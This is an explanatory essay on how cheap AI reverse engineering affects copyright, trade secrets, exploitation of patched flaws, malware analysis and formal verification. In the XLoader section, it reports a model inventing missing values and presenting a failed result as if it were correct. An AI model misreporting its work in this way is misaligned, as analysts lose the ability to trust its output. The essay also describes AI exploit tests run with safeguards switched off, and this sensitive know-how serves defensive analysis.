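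Companies that want to copy what a program does without infringing its copyright have used a "clean room". One team studies the original and writes a description, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from that description. This works because infringement requires copying. AI can do the second team's work very cheaply, but the original code may have been in the model's training data, particularly if that code was open source or had leaked, and an outsider cannot easily check. Courts do not appear to have decided whether an AI-written program can qualify as clean-room work.

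Matching decompilation is almost the reverse of a clean room, since the volunteers work from the original program and succeed only when their code reproduces it. Its legality is less certain than VGC suggests in calling these projects "technically legal" because they leave out the artwork and require players to supply their own copy. When Sega sued Accolade, the court excused the copying Accolade had done during analysis, but Accolade then sold games containing its own code, whereas decompilation projects publish the reconstruction itself. Take-Two sued the programmers behind the reverse-engineered *Grand Theft Auto III* in 2021, but the case ended in a settlement that left the question unresolved. People who work from the leaked *Grand Theft Auto VI* files are in a far worse position, because they never had a lawful copy.

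### Trade secrets that AI can work out

Companies also rely on trade-secret law, which covers information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and it must not be "readily ascertainable through proper means". Reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper means under the Act. EU law allows anybody who lawfully has a product to take it apart and study it, unless a valid contract forbids this. So a company that buys a rival's program and uses AI to discover how it works has generally not stolen a secret, though it may have broken a licence or the ban on circumvention.

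The word "readily" in "readily ascertainable" may matter more as AI improves. A method that takes an expert six months to extract from a program can still be a trade secret, and its owner can sue an employee who takes it to a competitor. If an AI agent can extract it in twenty minutes for $16, which is roughly what GPT-6 Astra needed for a protected test program, the employee could argue that the method was not a secret. A cheap tool could weaken a company's rights even against people who never used it. The employee would still have to overcome the objection that nobody had actually extracted the method. The standard may also vary by state. California, for example, left "readily ascertainable" out of its definition of a trade secret.

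Courts may also consider scale. In *Compulife Software v Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that taking so much of the database was not necessarily proper just because anyone could look up a single quote. A company might make a similar argument against someone who used AI to decompile its entire program. The argument would probably be weaker, because the buyer of a program already has all of it, whereas the competitor in *Compulife* took the data from a server.

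In a 2002 *Yale Law Journal* article, Pamela Samuelson and Suzanne Scotchmer argued that the freedom to reverse engineer usually does innovators little harm because it takes time and money, which gives the first seller a head start. They added that some legal limit may be justified where copying becomes so quick and cheap that the head start disappears. As a precedent, they discussed the ten years of protection that Congress gave computer chip layouts in 1984 because competitors could copy them for a small fraction of the design cost. The law still allowed competitors to study a chip in order to design a different one.

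A similar law for software would have to distinguish a cloner who sells a studio's game before its release from an archivist who restores one that has been off sale for twenty years. A short period of protection after release would work fairly well for games, since most earn their money early, but less well for business software. Meanwhile, companies have a reason to keep valuable methods on their servers, where a competitor who buys the program gets no copy to study.

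## Security flaws and malware in programs without source code

When a company sells a program without its source code, it hides the program's mistakes as well as how it works. Most large programs contain undiscovered security flaws, and many attackers have failed to find them because compiled code is so laborious to read. A crack or a clone costs the publisher money, but a security flaw mostly harms the program's users, such as a school whose files a ransomware gang encrypts.

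### Why an update reveals the flaw it repairs

When a company fixes a flaw, it sends customers a new version of the program, which attackers can also get. They can compare it with the old version to see what changed. If a component has 20,000 functions and the update alters 30, they only have to study those 30. Customers who haven't installed the update still have the flaw, so the update can help attackers target them.

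The attacker must still understand the change and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to gain control. This used to take weeks of work by scarce experts, which gave customers time to update. In 2020 the security company Mandiant found that attackers had needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws it studied.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the work Anthropic's models could do. They chose 21 Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft fixed in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, and received the compiled code from before and after the update, the output of standard analysis tools and Microsoft's short public notice.

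Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, triggered 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for a total of about $2,200. It turned eight of them into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 15 but produced no full exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. The ratings reflect what human attackers find worth the effort, so they may need revising.

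Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on 18 repaired flaws in the browser Firefox, whose source code is public. Mythos Preview again produced eight exploits, the first in just under an hour. Its success rate was 44% on Firefox, with source code, and 38% on Windows, without it. The two sets of flaws are too different for a precise comparison, but withholding the source code evidently did little to protect Windows.

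The test leaves out much of a real attack, such as finding victims and avoiding detection. The Windows flaws help only an attacker who already has some access to the machine, and the Firefox test omitted the browser's other defences. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop its public models from doing such work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing how capable its models are, but the scoring was fairly strict, counting an exploit only if it worked on a fresh copy of the unrepaired version.

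### How quickly attackers now respond

Google's threat researchers measure the average time between the release of an update and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means attacks began, on average, before the update was released.

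This average is easy to misread because it combines attackers who discover a flaw themselves with attackers who learn about it from the update. If half of the attacks began 30 days before the update and half began 16 days after it, the average would be minus seven days, but customers would still have had about two weeks to install the update for half of the flaws.

Counts of how soon attacks follow publication are more useful. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers used between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attacks began within a day of publication for 36% of them and within a week for 63%. Rapid7, another security company, put the share within a week at 71% in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers move even faster when someone has published code that demonstrates the flaw.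 *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) puts the share within 48 hours at 91%.

All three figures include only flaws that somebody attacked. Attackers ignore most published flaws, so the figures do not measure how likely a particular flaw is to be attacked. That likelihood may be rising too. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 serious new flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

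Most of the fall from 63 days came before capable AI agents existed, so AI did not start this trend. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) stated that Google's Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reported that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked that quarter. The 8% is probably an undercount, because investigators can rarely tell from an exploit who or what wrote it. By the end of September, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) had concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and attack.

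Customers, meanwhile, are slow to install repairs. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median in the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches rose from 32 days in the latest edition, while organisations had many more urgent flaws to repair. Attackers most often got in through exploited flaws, which accounted for 31% of breaches. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) adds that, in Verizon's data, organisations had completely fixed only about a quarter of the known-exploited flaws detected in their systems.

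### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

AI models also find flaws that no update has yet revealed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of companies that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could search important software before attackers did. By May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. The total does not show how well AI works without source code, because companies such as Apple can search the source code of their own products. The Windows test and GPT-6 Astra's discovery in an up-to-date phone, reported by Irregular, are better evidence of that.

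Repairs lagged far behind discoveries in a separate search of 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Claude Mythos had listed 23,019 possible flaws by 22 May. Outside firms had checked 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8%. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports to the projects' maintainers, who had completed 97 repairs. Attackers can also study the update that delivers each repair.

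The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's cyber security agency, urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. New Zealand's agency, NCSC New Zealand, advises that AI shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks.

### Security products that attackers can study

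Many companies run software that watches their computers for intruders and malware. In *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, an article for the consultancy TrustedSec, Elze (2026) argues that the makers of this software assumed attackers would never understand how it works. TrustedSec used AI to study five commercial products. Work that had taken skilled analysts weeks took days, although people still had to check the results. The same approach worked on different vendors' products with little adjustment.

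A product that detects dangerous files on the customer's machine has to keep at least part of its detection logic there, just as Riot's Vanguard has to keep some of its checks on the player's PC. Some vendors refuse to sell to researchers or require large minimum orders. Elze thinks these restrictions mainly hinder honest researchers, since copies of the products end up on public websites anyway.

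Vendors can use the same AI tools on their own products, and they have the source code. Elze argues that their delay comes after the analysis. A fix has to go through testing, trial customers and a gradual release, which takes weeks or months, while an attacker can exploit a flaw within days of finding it. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed why vendors cannot simply skip those steps.

TrustedSec sells security advice and published no results for individual products, so its evidence is one firm's experience. But the reported savings are in line with the tests of AI agents on ordinary programs. Elze doesn't conclude that the products are useless, but he advises companies to depend more on measures that still work when the attacker understands them, such as letting computers run only approved programs, monitoring log-ins centrally and planting decoy accounts. Decoys still depend on keeping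 secret which accounts are fake, but each company chooses its own and can easily change them.

### Reading malware

Malware authors also rely on hiding their code, so cheaper reverse engineering helps people who study malware. XLoader, which steals information from infected computers, first appeared in 2020. Its developers keep the code encrypted until it runs and hide the addresses of their real servers among dozens of decoys. They also change the protection in each new version, so an analysis can be out of date by the time it is finished.

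*Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes how the security company Check Point used OpenAI's GPT-5 to analyse version 8.0 of the XLoader malware. Working out the outer layer of encryption took about 40 minutes. Recovering the names of the Windows functions it uses took 55 minutes, the hidden text 20 minutes and a sample of the server addresses 48 minutes. Bukhteyev estimated that AI had reduced days of work to hours.

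The timed stages add up to less than three hours, but the hardest stage, decrypting about a hundred separately protected functions, needed too much manual correction to time. The developers had scattered parts of the keys across the program, and the model could not find them all without help. It also invented missing values, and once converted a failed result into a form that looked correct. Bukhteyev's team stopped this by requiring it to quote evidence for every number.

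Check Point did not publish how it derived some of the keys, so that XLoader's developers could not use the information. It expects malware authors to adapt to AI. If a version of XLoader circulates for 30 days, cutting the analysis from ten days to one lets defenders understand it for 29 of those days instead of 20. The developers could regain their advantage by releasing versions more often, and AI may help them do that.

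Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an AI agent designed to work without a human analyst, reverse engineering a file and deciding whether it is malicious. Microsoft reports the agent's precision, which is the share of flagged files that were malicious, and its recall, which is the share of malicious files that it flagged.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
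|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers from public collections | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The second test was much closer to real use, and the agent missed about three quarters of the malware. As with rare cheaters, the share of correct warnings depends on how common malware is. Judging by the published figures, about 55% of the 4,000 files were malicious. If only 1% had been, about 94% of the agent's warnings would have been false at the same error rates. Project Ire therefore suits files that other tools have already found suspicious. Microsoft plans to include it in its Defender security software as a tool called Binary Analyzer, according to Microsoft's *Project Ire*.

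An AI agent can test an exploit by running it, but it has no automatic way to check whether it has classified a file correctly as malicious or harmless. Microsoft gives this as one reason malware classification has been so hard to automate.

### Proof instead of secrecy

Defenders have one task that can be checked automatically, which is proving mathematically that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that a model's mistakes therefore do no harm, since the checker rejects them and the model has to try again. Such proofs used to take experts years, so few companies attempted them.

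Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with its partner Theorem that started from 123 open-source libraries. Google already tests these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs. Claude turned 239 of the tests into proofs that the compiled test program finishes without a crash or memory error for every input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not cover all of these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

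The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, roughly 33 per processor instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random testing had missed.

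The guarantee covers only the parts of each library that the tests use, in programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most PCs use x86 processors, which are harder to model. On 30 October the security firm Zellic announced a proof covering a complete x86 program on Linux. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes it is the first such proof to be published.

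A proof also covers only the properties someone chose to state. A log-in program that accepts every password could still be proven never to crash. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is correctly describing what the program should do. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but notes that proven systems can still have bugs.

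Even with these limits, a proof offers protection that secrecy cannot, because attackers who read the code will not find the flaw they need. Makers of closed-source products could use the method too, since it works on compiled code. But it would not help a game publisher prevent copying, because a correct game is as easy to copy as a faulty one, and it would not hide an anti-cheat program's detection methods. Xiao and colleagues also recommend easier steps, such as rewriting critical parts in programming languages like Rust that prevent many memory errors.

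### Devices that rarely or never receive updates

Companies that control their own updates can respond to faster attacks. Firefox downloads fixes automatically and needs only a restart to apply them. Mozilla, its maker, has moved its minor releases from monthly to roughly weekly. Microsoft's managed update service for organisations takes about seven days to offer an update to 90% of devices, and forces a restart on day 11.

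In a simple model, the harm from earlier attacks depends on how quickly machines are updated. If half of the machines still without an update install it every m days, the share still exposed to an attack t days after the update's release is 2^(−t/m).

| Median time to install | Exposed if the attack comes after 60 days | After 7 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (invented, for a program that updates itself) | almost none | 20% | 79% |
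| 32 days (Verizon's earlier median) | 27% | 86% | 98% |
| 87 days (Moody's) | 62% | 95% | 99% |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Faster attacks remove much of the protection people used to get from updating quickly, though they can regain some of it by updating even sooner. Equipment that never receives updates was already exposed, so for its owners the cost of an attack matters more than the timing. Anthropic spent about $2,000 on computing for each Windows exploit, which is close to the cost at which small products became worth attacking in the first section's hypothetical example. A little-known model of camera or hospital pump could therefore become worth attacking for the first time.

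Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems, medical devices and connected household devices as the most exposed. A factory may be able to stop its machinery for updates only on fixed dates, and often only the manufacturer can change a device's software. Updates can also make older devices less safe, because attackers can study a fix for a current model to find a flaw that remains in an unsupported model with the same code.

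Intruders are also harder to notice on such equipment. Kutscher reports that spies target routers and similar network devices because these usually cannot run security software. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep activity records for only 90 days.

When an organisation is late in installing a security patch, the harm often falls on people who had no say in the delay, such as hospital patients. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through Windows computers 59 days after Microsoft had released a patch, and hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. That gap is weak evidence of how long attackers need to study a patch, because the worm used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

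Device manufacturers have weaker reasons to act than Mozilla or Microsoft, because customers have usually paid in full before a flaw is found. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require makers of connected products to supply security updates, normally for at least five years, but it excludes medical devices, which have their own rules. A hospital can isolate a vulnerable device on a separate network and watch its traffic until the device is replaced. Few households could do the same for a camera or a television, and the owner may never learn that criminals are using it to attack others.
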